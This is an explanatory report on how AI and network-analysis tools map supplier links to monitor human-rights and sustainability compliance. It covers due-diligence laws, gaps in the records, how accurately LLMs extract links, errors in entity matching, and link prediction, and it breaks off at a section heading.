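# AI and network analysis in monitoring supply chains for human-rights and sustainability compliance: reliability, false positives and oversight

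## Supply-chain due diligence and how monitoring tools work

Supply-chain monitoring for human rights and sustainability means finding out which firms contribute to a product and whether any of them has ties to forced labour, deforestation or similar abuse. For a long time companies did this with questionnaires, contract clauses and factory visits. Many now also use software that gathers trade and company records, joins them into a map of suppliers, estimates undocumented connections, and flags suppliers, shipments or sites for possible violations. A buyer may drop a factory because of a flag, and a customs officer may hold a container, so it matters how the software produces flags and how often they are wrong.

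### Why companies lose sight of their suppliers

A company knows the firms it pays, which are its direct suppliers, or tier 1. The firms that sell to them are tier 2, and each further tier is one more supply step away. A shirt retailer has a contract and an address for the factory that sews its shirts, but usually has neither for the mill that wove the cloth. The factory may prefer not to name the mill, since the retailer could then deal with it directly.

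The number of firms adds to the difficulty. Pichler, Diem and colleagues (2023), in *Building an alliance to map global supply networks*, put the world economy at more than 300 million firms joined by an estimated 13 billion supply links. The number of links is extrapolated from an average of about 40 domestic suppliers per firm, according to *Understanding supply networks would have a significant impact*, published by the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where several of the team work. If every firm had 40 suppliers and none of them overlapped, a company would have 40 firms at tier 1, 1,600 at tier 2 and 64,000 at tier 3. Real suppliers overlap a great deal, which lowers these totals, but some firms have tens of thousands of direct suppliers. Pichler and colleagues argue that a firm has great difficulty reconstructing the upper tiers on its own because it can observe only its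 direct suppliers and customers.

Forced labour often occurs in those upper tiers, among firms that the brand has never dealt with. *Deploying AI To Shed Light On The Murky Depths* (2026), a briefing for managers by the law firm Steptoe, points out that supplier codes of conduct and certificates can therefore miss it.

### What the law requires a company to know

Under Principle 17 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, human-rights due diligence is a continuing process that covers a company's operations and supply chain. The company assesses actual and potential harm to people, acts to prevent or mitigate it, tracks whether the action worked and communicates how it has dealt with the harm. In ordinary business use, by contrast, due diligence means the checks a buyer makes before an acquisition to protect itself. The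 Principles are not themselves law. They say that a company with too many suppliers to examine them all should identify the general areas where the risk to people is most significant and begin there.

Governments have since legislated in three ways, and these differ sharply in how much a company has to know.

A disclosure duty obliges a company to publish what it does about abuse, but can require it to know very little. Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires businesses with a turnover above £36 million to publish an annual statement, but a business can comply by reporting that it took no action. Reform proposals listed on LexBlog include removing this option. A bill before Parliament in 2026 would prescribe the statement's topics, require accuracy and allow fines of up to £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is greater, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Immigration and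 Asylum Bill transforms modern slavery reporting by businesses* (2026). The EU's reporting rules are more demanding, but they still let a company fill gaps in its supply-chain data with estimates.

A due-diligence duty requires a company to look for harm and address it, not only to publish information. The company must therefore know where in its supply chain harm is likely, and know enough about those places to act.

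An import ban, such as the American law against goods from Xinjiang or the EU's regulation on products of forced labour, applies to the goods themselves, so a company has to know which farm, mill and factory a particular consignment came from. A finding that cotton from a certain region is high-risk may be a good start for due diligence, but it will not get a container released.

### The EU directive after its amendments

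The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 is the widest-reaching of the due-diligence laws, but lawmakers cut it back before any company had to comply. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) set the text now in force, which covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide net turnover above €1.5 billion, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. It also covers foreign companies with turnover above €1.5 billion inside the EU. Member states must write it into national law by 26 July 2028 and apply it from 26 July 2029.

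The directive sets no fixed number of tiers that a company must examine. The duty covers direct and indirect business partners throughout the company's "chain of activities", which for a shirt reaches back to the raw cotton. The amendments changed how deeply the company must search, and Article 8 now prescribes two stages. In the scoping exercise, the company uses only "reasonably available information" to identify general areas where harm is most likely and most severe, based on factors such as the sector, the product and how well the country enforces its laws. It then assesses only those areas in depth. The earlier text had called for a full mapping, and Accountancy Europe (2026), a federation of the accounting profession, describes the change as a shift from mapping entities to scoping areas.

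The directive also limits what a company may ask its suppliers. During scoping, a company should generally not request information from business partners. During the in-depth assessment, it may ask only for what is necessary. If the partner has fewer than 5,000 employees, as the great majority of firms do, the company may ask only when it cannot reasonably get the information by other means. If several areas look equally bad, it may start with those that involve its direct partners. The directive does not penalize a company for missing an abuse if it took appropriate measures.

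All this favours software. Article 8 lists "digital solutions" among the resources a company may use. Companies must also try other means before writing to a small mill, and a tool that scans trade records and news reports is an obvious option. It is less clear whether an expensive commercial database counts as reasonably available. The European Union text gives companies flexibility in judging that, and the Commission's general guidelines are not due until July 2027. A company that used independent third-party verification may still be liable under national law.

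### Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany already has a Supply Chain Due Diligence Act, which has applied since 2023 and covers companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country. It obliges them to analyse risks, run a complaints system and respond to violations. Unlike the EU text, the Act sets different duties for direct and indirect suppliers. The regular risk analysis covers the company's own business and its direct suppliers. For indirect suppliers, section 9 requires action once the company has "substantiated knowledge", meaning factual indications that a violation there is possible. A flag from a monitoring tool could well count as such an indication. The rule therefore gives companies a reason not to look beyond their direct suppliers, because they will then find fewer indications that oblige them to act.

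Enforcement has meanwhile weakened. In September 2025 the economics ministry told the responsible authority, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control, to pursue only "serious" violations, and in November the online form for companies' annual reports went out of service, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026). *Changes to the German Supply Chain Act*, a notice from the chambers of commerce (DIHK), explains that a pending amendment would abolish the annual report but keep the due-diligence duties. ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* reported that on 19 August 2026 the Act was still in force and the Bundestag had not voted on the amendment. It also reported that only 38 of the 101 posts planned for the authority's supply-chain department had staff working on supply-chain checks. A larger change is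 planned, as the governing coalition agreed in July 2026 to adopt the EU directive, which has much higher thresholds, without additions. Van Rinsum's *Reformpaket der Koalition* (2026) reported the decision under a headline that called the result a law for 150 companies.

Britain is moving the other way, but so far it has only announced its plans. In *Responsible Business Conduct*, a written statement of 4 November, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds (2026), told Parliament that the government will legislate for mandatory human-rights due diligence. The duty would apply to UK businesses with a global turnover above £350 million and foreign businesses with a UK turnover above that figure. They would have to identify, assess and address risks of human-rights abuse and labour exploitation in their operations and supply chains, in line with the UN Guiding Principles. A regulator could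 order goods off the market in Great Britain if it found forced labour and the business had also failed in its due diligence. On that wording, a company that had made proper checks could keep selling a product later found to involve forced labour, so the power is weaker than an outright ban. The statement does not limit the duty to particular supply-chain tiers, and it gives no date beyond "as soon as parliamentary time allows".

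The Commons business committee had pressed for stronger safeguards since a hearing at which a representative of the fashion retailer Shein repeatedly declined to confirm whether its products contained Chinese cotton (UK Parliament, *Government will legislate on forced labour in supply chains after BIST reports*, 2026). Retailers and industry bodies welcomed the government's plan to legislate, but there was concern that it leaves out environmental harm (Sillitoe, *Missing part*, 2026). The campaign group Labour Behind the Label shares that concern. Writing for the group, Ivanova also warned against limiting the duty to forced labour, because underpaid wages, forced overtime and unsafe buildings would then be overlooked (*One step closer to corporate responsibility*, 2026).

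### A cotton shirt passes through a monitoring tool

Suppose a retailer called Kestrel Bay sells a white cotton shirt. The retailer, its suppliers and all the probabilities below are invented. Kestrel Bay's purchase orders name only Orrin Garments, a sewing factory in Bangladesh, so the tool has to find the other firms in the shirt's supply chain.

A monitoring tool begins by collecting records: the retailer's own orders, customs and shipping data, company registers, annual reports, supplier lists published by other brands, and web pages. One shipping record from 14 months ago lists a consignment of cotton cloth from Velmar Textiles to "ORRIN GMTS LTD". A supplier relationship stated in a document, like this one, is a recorded link. A careful tool also stores each link's provenance, meaning the source that supports it and when the tool retrieved that source. Coverage is a weak point from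 the start. Pichler and colleagues found that commercial datasets of supply links can include over 200,000 firms and 500,000 links, and tend to favour large listed companies. 200,000 firms is less than a tenth of one per cent of the 300 million firms worldwide.

The next step is entity resolution, which means deciding whether names in different records refer to the same firm. For example, "ORRIN GMTS LTD" in one record may or may not be "Orrin Garments Limited (Unit 2)" in the register. Software compares spellings, addresses, registration numbers and owners. If it wrongly merges two firms, it attributes one firm's suppliers and bad press to the other. If it wrongly keeps them apart, the shirt can't be traced past the factory to the cloth. Analysts must also decide what to count as one firm. Rolf, Inoue and Lang (2026), in *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated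 Supply Network*, used MarkLines, a commercial database of the car industry that mixes single plants with their parent companies, and consolidated the entries into groups. That suits a study of how shortages spread, but it can hide the detail needed to monitor labour abuse, which happens at a particular plant.

Once the names are settled, the tool builds the supply network, a graph whose nodes are firms and whose directed links run from supplier to customer. The shirt now has a short chain from Velmar to Orrin to Kestrel Bay. Networks built this way have large gaps. In the one that Rolf and colleagues built, which has 76,986 firms and 197,077 links, 44,244 firms have no links because the database covers none of their supply relations. The database also covers little beyond tier 1.

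The records do not show where Velmar buys its yarn, so the tool estimates the likely supplier. Estimating the missing links of a supply network from partial or aggregate data is called network reconstruction. A firm is more likely to buy from another that is nearby and whose products complement its own. With enough known pairs of trading firms, a machine-learning model can learn such patterns and score the unknown pairs. Here the model gives a probability of 0.6 that Velmar buys from Tarsin Spinning. This is called an inferred link because the relationship is estimated by the model and not stated in any document.

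Even a correct link between two firms may have nothing to do with the shirt. Tarsin might sell Velmar polyester thread, for example. In the car-industry network, only 6.3% of the links had a named product, and Rolf and colleagues had to impute the products for the rest. However a tool handles this gap, a chain of links between firms does not by itself show that a particular material moved along it.

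The tool then attaches evidence of abuse, which it draws from government lists, court records, reports by non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and the press, and for some harms satellite images. A language model extracts the firm, the type of abuse and the date from a local news story about a spinning mill that withheld migrant workers' passports. The story refers to "Tarsin Group", which owns four mills, so the tool must again match a name to a mill, and it estimates a 0.7 probability that it has the right one. Kestrel Bay now has what specialists call exposure, meaning that a path in the network leads from the company to a suspected violator.

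A score boils this down to one number. Suppose the tool is certain that Orrin supplies Kestrel Bay and 95% sure that the shipping record refers to the right Orrin. If the uncertainties are independent of one another, the chance that the whole path holds is

0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.40.

The result depends on the news story being true, and it does not establish what kind of yarn Tarsin sold. Many tools use a cruder method, adding weighted points for country, sector and product. Users can rank suppliers by the total, but it is not a probability.

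Whether the tool flags a firm depends on a cut-off. At 0.3 it flags Tarsin, but at 0.5 it doesn't, and Kestrel Bay gets no alert. Someone has to choose the cut-off, and that choice determines how many innocent firms are flagged and how many guilty ones are missed.

Finally, a person decides what to do. A competent analyst opens the flag, sees that one link in the chain is only an estimate, and asks Orrin for the invoices on its cloth and yarn. Depending on the answer, Kestrel Bay may close the case, press for the return of the passports, or suspend the relationship. The European Union directive allows suspension only as a last resort, and the company must first assess whether suspending would do manifestly more harm than the abuse it could not stop. The analyst may also need evidence that no database holds. Ivanova wrote that Labour Behind the Label wants companies to work with independent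 trade unions and to use testimony that workers have given in confidence to a trusted person, away from the factory.

### Who uses the tools, and how to read their accuracy

Large companies are the main customers for monitoring tools, which they use to comply with the laws described above and to avoid scandals and seized goods. Customs authorities use similar software to choose which shipments to inspect. Investors screen the companies they hold for exposure to abuse, and NGOs and university researchers trace goods from factory to brand to publish what they find. Commercial providers include Altana, Exiger, Kharon, Prewave, Sayari and Sourcemap. Their methods vary. Sayari draws on company registers and trade records, whereas Sourcemap has suppliers name their own suppliers, tier by tier. Open Supply Hub, a non-profit, publishes a free map of production sites. Some companies, including Amazon,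 build their own systems.

Five terms help describe how well these tools perform. A false positive is an incorrect flag on a supplier, link or site. A false negative is a real link or violation that the tool misses. Precision is the share of flags, or of predicted links, that are correct. Recall is the share of real cases that the tool finds. The base rate is the share of real cases in the population screened.

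If Tarsin did withhold passports but never sold yarn to Velmar, the flag on the mill is right and the link to the shirt is a false positive. Published figures seldom make clear which of the two they measure. Amazon, as quoted by Steptoe, reports that its tools flag about nine in ten "high-risk supplier sites" with "85% overall accuracy". The first figure is recall, and a site can count as high-risk without any confirmed abuse. Overall accuracy normally means the share of all sites that a tool classifies correctly, so where bad sites are rare, a tool that never flagged anything would also score well. Neither figure gives the precision, meaning the share of flags that are correct, which a supplier that has been flagged would most want to know.

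## Recorded supplier links and what the records leave out

Companies record supplier links when they have a reason to. Firms report sales to the tax office because the law requires it. A listed company names its biggest customers so that investors can see how much it depends on them, and a cloth mill names a famous brand on its website to win more business. Because none of these records are made to trace forced labour, the suppliers that matter most for that purpose, such as a small spinning mill three tiers up, often do not appear in any available document.

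### Where recorded links come from

*Firm-level production networks* (Bacilieri, Borsos and colleagues, 2026) compares tax records from Ecuador and Hungary with the commercial database FactSet and with published results for other countries. *Reconstructing supply networks* (Mungo, Brintrup and colleagues, 2023) reviews the same kinds of source. The table draws mainly on these two surveys.

| Source | What it shows | What it leaves out |
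|---|---|---|
| Value-added-tax (VAT) records | Sales between firms registered in one country, usually with amounts | Foreign suppliers, exempt firms, sales below a reporting threshold |
| Bank payments | Transfers between firms' accounts | Often firms that use another bank; what the money was for |
| Credit agencies' files | Partners that a firm lists when the agency asks | Partners beyond the maximum number; amounts |
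| US bills of lading | Seaborne shipments, including those of private firms | Goods that travel by air or land, or never reach the US |
| Annual reports | The main customers or suppliers of listed companies | Smaller partners; unlisted companies |
| Commercial databases | Links compiled from reports, websites, press releases and sometimes shipments | Most small firms and most links; usually amounts |
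| Company websites and news | Relationships that somebody chose to publicise | Relationships that nobody wanted to publicise |

VAT records come closest to a full list of supplier links. Bacilieri and colleagues found that where firms must report every domestic sale to another firm, the average firm has about 40 suppliers. In some other datasets, the average is below three. Firms in different countries are unlikely to differ that much, so most of the gap must come from how people collected the data.

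Changes to Hungary's rules provide a direct test of how reporting thresholds affect the records. Until 2018 most firms there had to report only transactions above about 3.7 million forints, or roughly $10,000. The threshold then fell to about $1,000, and by 2021 it had practically disappeared. The number of recorded transactions jumped each time because firms had to report more of their existing trade. Other countries still set thresholds, from €250 in Belgium to about €3,000 in Spain. A workshop that does a few days' sewing for a larger factory could therefore appear in Belgium's records but not in Spain's.

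Anyone tracing a shirt through the tax records has to stop at the border because, as Pichler and colleagues point out, nobody has connected the national maps to one another. Researchers and policymakers usually cannot get access to even one country's map, and a retailer is less likely to get it than they are.

Payment data, by contrast, can include transfers that are not purchases. Brazil's central bank runs two systems that record firms' wire transfers of any size, including loans and subsidies. In 2014 the transfers added up to 20 times the country's GDP, so much of that money cannot have been payment for goods. Two Dutch datasets cover only payments between clients of the same bank. In Japan, credit agencies ask firms to name their suppliers and customers but allow only 24 or 60 names, depending on the agency, so a large manufacturer's list stops at an arbitrary point.

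Monitoring tools therefore depend heavily on public documents, which mostly concern listed companies. American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose any customer that brings in 10% or more of its revenue, so it has to disclose ten customers at most. A listed chemical company could sell dye to a thousand textile mills without having to name any of them. FactSet and Bloomberg also use investor presentations, company websites and press releases. Even so, Mungo and colleagues counted fewer than 3 million firms, under 1% of the world's total, in all the datasets that they knew of, including the confidential national ones.

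### Why the gaps are not random

Records are more likely to include large firms and large transactions, so the resulting supply-chain map is distorted as well as incomplete. If links were missing at random, a tool would still miss some violations, but the map's structure would be roughly right.

FactSet distorts which firms look like hubs. In the complete tax data from Ecuador and Hungary, the firms with the most customers have about ten times as many partners as the firms with the most suppliers. Bacilieri and colleagues compared the distributions using a tail exponent, which is lower when very large counts are more common. The exponent for numbers of suppliers was 2.38 in Ecuador and 2.69 in Hungary, and for numbers of customers it was 1.59 and 1.42. FactSet shows the opposite pattern, with 1.73 for suppliers and 2.39 for customers. Someone who knew only FactSet would conclude that the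 largest hubs are buyers with many suppliers, and a tool that used it to rank firms by their number of connections would repeat the mistake.

The share of missing connections also grows with each tier. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks*, had no complete real network to experiment on, so they generated artificial ones for six countries from public statistics on firm sizes and trade between industries. To see what happens when a dataset keeps only major suppliers, they deleted every link worth less than 1% of the buyer's spending. Between 27% and 44% of direct connections from suppliers to customers survived, compared with 1% to 12% of connections to customers' customers and less than 4% of those one step further on.

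This happens mostly because a path remains only if all its links do. If 30% of links remain, independently of one another, then so do 9% of two-step paths and under 3% of three-step paths. The exact figures depend on how the networks were built. Bhattathiripad and Veetil set the average firm's number of suppliers at about 50 and spread its spending as evenly as the other data allowed, so a typical link was worth about 2% of spending and a 1% cut-off removed a great many links. Their average of 53 partners, compared with 2.2 in the largest available sample of American firms, is also mostly an assumption rather than a measurement. But in any network with many small links, a cut-off tends to remove a larger share of long paths than of single links. This is a problem for monitoring because forced labour often occurs several tiers from the brand.

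Whether a small supplier link matters depends on the question being asked. A company deciding where to look first may reasonably ignore a mill that supplies half a per cent of its cloth. But under an import ban on particular goods, the link matters because a given shipment may contain that mill's cloth.

Other links are missing because firms choose not to disclose them. Supplier lists are commercially sensitive, since a competitor could approach the same factory. *Snippet-Driven Supply Chain Discovery with LLMs* (Fukada and Mizuno, 2026) describes a similar imbalance on the web, where firms publish relationships that make them look credible and leave out those that are confidential, strategically sensitive or uninteresting. A mill will readily name a well-known fashion brand as a customer, but the brand has no such reason to name the mill. Neither will publicize its link to a subcontractor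 that keeps its workers' passports.

### From web text to a link

Because formal records leave out so much, several research groups now use language models to collect links from the web. In Fukada and Mizuno's method, for example, the software sends a search engine each firm's name together with phrases such as "major suppliers" or "key customers". The search engine returns a list of pages, each with a title and a snippet, the short extract shown under a search result. A language model reads the numbered snippets and lists every business relationship they support, giving the partner's name, the type of relationship, the product and the number of the supporting snippet. The software then adds the web address, tries to match the partner to a firm already in the network, and draws the link.

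Fukada and Mizuno began with 130,685 Chinese firms. Of these, 4,509 were listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen, and the rest were unlisted firms with revenue above $130 million. The software found 722,115 links among 522,920 firms. The researchers compared these with the 6,534 links in CSMAR, a database compiled from the annual reports of listed Chinese companies. Those reports typically name only the five largest suppliers and customers. When the researchers counted only the web links found for listed companies, they still had about nine times as many as CSMAR.

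The larger number needs some care. It includes relationships that the model labelled as partnerships or as membership of the same corporate group, because the researchers discarded only those of unknown type. Many of the links also rest on weak sources. The software sorts websites into five tiers:

- company websites
- government and stock-exchange sites
- trusted financial news
- general media
- everything else, including forums and sites that copy from others

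About 439,000 links, three-fifths of the total, are supported only by the lowest tier. An analyst who keeps only the top three tiers is left with 273,332 links, and one who counts only company websites is left with 4,957.

Fukada and Mizuno state that the tiers are not estimates of precision, so it would be wrong to treat the 4,957 links as true and the others as doubtful. They evaluated the method for cost and coverage, and did not check a sample of links to see how many were real. A mill may exaggerate the list of customers on its own website, and an obscure trade directory may have copied a shipping record accurately. The software can also put links in the wrong tier, because it recognises a company's website by comparing the web address with the names of the two firms.

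Snippets also leave out most of what is on the page. In a trial with 100 listed companies, the model extracted an average of 35 relationships per company from snippets and 697 from the full text of the same pages. Using the full text required the model to process 251 times as much material, and a third of the pages could not be fetched or used. The trial did not check whether the relationships were correct, so it is unknown how many of the extra ones were genuine.

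The firms that appear most often are the ones people write about. In the annual-report database, the best-connected company is State Grid, the electricity network operator, with 29 links. In the web network it is Huawei, with 1,610, followed by the car maker BYD with 558. Huawei is not listed on the stock market, so the web data fill a real gap. But Fukada and Mizuno also see a bias in them towards consumer brands and companies that make many announcements. When only company websites are counted, BYD drops out of the top ten and the oil company CNPC moves up to second place. Journalists have little to write about a spinning mill that sells unbranded yarn to weavers.

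### How many of the extracted links are right

Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, did check their results by hand. They studied the semiconductor industry using archived company webpages from 2015 to 2025. Their software kept only pages that linked to another semiconductor firm's website. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then read about 200,000 of these pages and decided whether the company supplied the linked firm, bought from it, was its partner, owned it or belonged to it. The researchers told the model to report no relationship if the text was unclear. The whole job cost about $130.

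Several people then labelled 100 pages by hand. When the model reported a relationship, it was right 88% of the time (precision 0.884), and it found 70% of the relationships that the human readers found (recall 0.704). The published figures fit a sample in which 54 pages contained a relationship and 46 did not, with the model finding 38 of the 54 and raising 5 false alarms. With so few cases, the true precision could plausibly be between about 0.75 and 0.95.

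Köse and colleagues also balanced the sample so that pages without a relationship would not dominate it, which tends to raise precision. At the same error rates, if only one page in five contained a relationship, the model would find about 141 of the 200 relationships in 1,000 pages and raise about 87 false alarms, giving a precision of 0.62. They do not report how common relationships were among all the pages, so the precision of the finished network is uncertain.

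Köse and colleagues also compared their network with S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database. Among the 493 firms or groups that appeared in both, the websites yielded 1,692 supplier links and S&P had 3,031. Only 380 links were in both. Given how many links each firm has, chance alone would have produced about 165 matches, so the two sources clearly capture some of the same real relationships. Köse and colleagues regard the 78% of their links that S&P lacks as a valuable addition to the commercial data. Many probably are, but any one of them may be a discovery or a mistake, and the comparison cannot show which.

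The overlap is a better guide to what the method misses. The websites yielded only 380 of S&P's 3,031 links, or one in eight. The recall of 0.704 is much higher because the hand-labelled test covered only pages that the software had already selected, so a relationship that no company mentions on its website could not count as a miss.

Accuracy on news articles has been broadly similar. Mungo and colleagues report that one group of researchers reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.72 on sentences from the press, and 0.81 in a follow-up with a better language model. The F1 score for the semiconductor websites was 0.784. These tests used different texts and different mixtures of easy and hard cases, so they do not show which source is better.

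A smaller study found that general webpages rarely state who supplies whom. Qi, Qi and Wagh (2026), in *Coverage-Aware Web Crawling for Domain-Specific Supplier Discovery*, looked for makers of semiconductor equipment. Their software read 144 pages over five rounds, using the gaps in its findings after each round to decide where to search next. Of the 542 relations it extracted, only two linked a supplier to a company it supplied. Nearly half, 261, linked a company to a product it made, and most of the rest gave a company's sector or location. Industry pages tend to state that a firm "serves customers worldwide" without naming them. Fukada and Mizuno found far more links, partly because they searched for each firm's suppliers and customers by name and accepted looser relationships.

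To measure precision, Qi and colleagues had a language model compare 82 of the relations with the pages they came from. The model classified 51 as correct, 26 as incorrect and 5 as ambiguous. Precision was 66.2% on a lenient count, which leaves out the ambiguous cases, and 62.2% on a strict count, which treats them as errors. Both supply relations were classified as correct, but two cases are very weak evidence. For partnerships, precision was only 52.9% on the lenient count. In some cases the extracting model had inferred a partnership because two firms appeared on the same page, for example when an employee of one spoke at an industry event. This kind of error is worrying for supply-chain monitoring because a trade-fair programme could link a clothing brand to a mill it has never bought from.

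No person confirmed those verdicts, and a model acting as judge may be prone to the same errors as the model it judges. The study also reports that all 542 relations were "type-consistent", so, for example, every supply relation joined two companies rather than a company and a city. This check is useful for catching errors of form, but a false link between two real companies would still pass.

### When two firms become one

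Even a correctly extracted link can be attached to the wrong firm. Suppose the shirt's cloth comes from Velmar Textiles Ltd, an invented weaving firm with a clean record. Another invented firm, Velmar Textile Mills Ltd, is in a different city and has a court judgment against it for child labour. The two firms have different owners and have never traded with each other.

Entity-resolution software usually begins by removing endings such as "Ltd" and converting everything to lower case, then measures how similar the remaining names are. A common measure is Jaro–Winkler similarity, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives extra credit when names begin with the same letters. The basic Jaro score averages the share of characters matched in the first name, the share matched in the second, and the share of matched characters that are in the same order. For example, all 15 characters of "velmar textiles",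 counting the space, appear in the same order in the 20-character name "velmar textile mills".

(15/15 + 15/20 + 15/15) / 3 ≈ 0.917

Winkler's adjustment closes 10% of the remaining distance to 1 for each matching opening letter, up to four letters.

0.917 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.917) ≈ 0.95

Qi and colleagues merged firms that scored above 0.85. Their score included shared products and locations as well as names, but a score based only on names would merge the two Velmars.

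The court judgment now appears on the weaving firm's record, along with all of the other firm's suppliers and customers. A cotton trader that has only ever dealt with Velmar Textile Mills therefore appears to be in Kestrel Bay's supply chain, and every other customer of the weaving firm gets the same false connection. Retailers that buy from Velmar Textile Mills may see a larger company whose record looks better than it should. An analyst who checks the court judgment will find that it is genuine, but may not check which firm it applies to.

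A stricter cut-off prevents this merger but makes the software more likely to count one firm as two. If a web page uses a former or translated name for the weaving firm, the spelling may be so different that the software treats it as a new firm. Fukada and Mizuno tried to prevent this with lists of alternative names, using spelling similarity only for names that were still unmatched. They still call matching a bottleneck, because abbreviations, translations and subsidiaries can split one firm into several.

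For much of their work, Köse and colleagues treated each web address as one firm so that they did not have to compare company names. This merged Sony's chip factories with its American mobile-phone business, because they all use Sony's address. Samsung's national subsidiaries also share one website. Like the consolidated car-industry data, the resulting network does not distinguish individual plants. If one Samsung factory had a labour violation, the network could not show which customers buy from that factory.

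### Access to Chinese company data

Company registers are the obvious way to tell the two Velmars apart, since they give each firm's address and registration number. For Chinese firms, foreign researchers often used commercial services built on these records, such as Qichacha, Tianyancha and the financial-data provider Wind. Access became harder in 2022 and 2023. Wind told some customers in late 2022 that new rules from the cybersecurity regulator required it to restrict users abroad, according to two sources quoted by Zhu and Xie (2023) in *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules*. In a Reuters story carried by ThePrint, a Wind user in Hong Kong said a salesperson had given the law on cross-border data transfers as the reason for withholding shareholder information.

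The restrictions were narrower than some headlines implied. More than ten overseas users told Bloomberg (2023) that they had lost access to Wind's corporate registry but could still use its other data. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) reported that Qichacha began asking for a Chinese phone number in April 2023. Outsiders could then no longer easily check American government reports that had relied on Qichacha. Later that year, Qichacha obtained Beijing's approval for an overseas version, starting with business customers in Singapore and Hong Kong. The company told the South China Morning Post that the overseas version would offer the same types of data as the domestic service.

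These reports concern registration, ownership and legal records, not lists of suppliers, so the effect on a supply map is indirect. Without the registers, a tool has less evidence for deciding whether two similar names refer to the same company, and it may fail to detect that a blacklisted factory and its apparently independent replacement have the same owner.

Collecting information inside China has also become riskier. Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023) described a crackdown on foreign auditors and due-diligence firms. In 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Order No. 834 on supply-chain security. Alexander, writing for Sayari, says Article 13 puts supplier audits, surveys and site investigations under existing data and national-security law. Sayari sells data from company registers, so it has a commercial interest in Alexander's argument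 that the order makes such data more valuable. The law firm Faegre Drinker quotes Article 14, which lets the authorities investigate and act against those who help to carry out foreign measures that harm China's supply chains. A Chinese mill could reasonably hesitate to answer a foreign customer's questions about cotton from Xinjiang.

### Missing links and stale links

With so many reasons for a link to be missing, its absence is weak evidence that two firms do not trade. How weak depends on the source. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that Velmar Textiles buys yarn from Tarsin Spinning, and then finds no record of it. Suppose also that the source would show a real link of this kind one time in eight, which was the share of S&P's links that the semiconductor websites yielded. The chance that the two firms trade is then

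(0.3 × 0.875) / (0.3 × 0.875 + 0.7) ≈ 0.27.

The search has hardly changed the probability of a link. If both firms were in the same country and its tax records captured 95% of domestic sales, the same calculation would give about 2%, and the analyst could reasonably drop the idea of a link. A tool that displays "no connection found" in both cases does not show this difference.

Some companies are missing from the records by accident. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, was missing from the web archive that Köse and colleagues used, apparently because of a technical fault. They noticed because a map of the chip industry makes no sense without TSMC, and they added its press releases by hand. The same fault could remove a spinning mill without anyone noticing. Models that predict unseen links are meant to fill such gaps, but they are trained on the same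 incomplete records.

Stale links cause the opposite problem. Köse and colleagues cite studies of tax data in which around 55% of supplier links change from one year to the next. If that means 55% of links end within a year, only about 39% would last 14 months, the age of the shipping record that connected Velmar to Orrin Garments. The average includes many one-off purchases, and a link to an established cloth supplier probably lasts longer. Still, a tool that treats the record as current should show that assumption.

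Monitoring software may keep flagging a company for a mill it dropped after discovering abuse, while the company's new supplier is not yet in any database. Old supplier links can still be useful, because goods made under the earlier arrangement may be in a warehouse or on sale, but they record past relationships. Even if software retrieved a web page recently, the relationships it lists may be out of date, because companies leave customer lists online for years.

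Supplier links sometimes disappear from a database even though the firms still trade with each other. Bacilieri and colleagues found that the number of firms and links in FactSet fell in 2022 and 2023 because of problems in recording the data, so they used the 2021 figures instead. A monitoring tool that compared one year with the next would have reported that thousands of firms had stopped trading with each other.

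## Inferred supplier links and how accurate they are

No record shows where Velmar Textiles, the weaving firm in the shirt example, buys its yarn, so the monitoring tool inferred a link to Tarsin Spinning with a probability of 0.6. A tool can seldom trace a shirt back to a cotton farm without inferred links, which rest on a model's estimate rather than a document.

Models of supply networks have two main uses. Link prediction estimates whether one particular firm supplies another. Network inference, as Mungo and colleagues call it in their review, produces a whole network whose overall properties resemble those of the real one, such as how many suppliers firms have and how much each industry buys from the others. An inferred network can match these properties even if most of its individual links are wrong.

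### Predicting one link at a time

A developer starts with a group of firms whose supplier links are already on record and lists every pair in a table. Each pair appears twice, once in each order, because firm A selling to firm B is a different link from firm B selling to firm A. The developer then adds features that might explain a link, such as each firm's sector and sales, the distance between them, and whether they share a customer. The final column holds a 1 if the records show a link and a 0 if they do not.

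A program called a classifier then learns which combinations of features tend to go with a 1. Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The developer holds back part of the list to test the classifier. The classifier gives each new pair a score between 0 and 1, and the tool draws a link if the score is above a cut-off.

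Nearly every entry in the final column is 0 because most pairs of firms have no supply link, a problem called class imbalance. With so few links to learn from, a classifier may predict 0 for almost every pair. Developers therefore discard most of the unlinked pairs before training, often until half of the remaining pairs are linked. Every machine-learning study of this kind in Mungo and colleagues' review used this method, called undersampling. It improves training but makes the resulting scores easy to misread.

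A graph neural network uses few hand-picked features. It takes two firms and their known partners and represents each firm as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network updates every firm's list using its neighbours' lists. After several layers, the network averages the lists and converts the result into a probability that the two firms are linked. It can detect patterns that no researcher thought to specify, but it is harder to tell why it predicted a particular link. It also needs known links to work from, and a small spinning mill may have none on record.

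Researchers first predicted links between firms to recommend new business partners. One early model in the review covered about 30,000 Japanese manufacturers and suggested new suppliers or customers to them. A well-matched firm that has never traded with the manufacturer is a good suggestion for that purpose, but it is a false positive in human-rights monitoring, which aims to find existing links.

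### From car parts to whole countries

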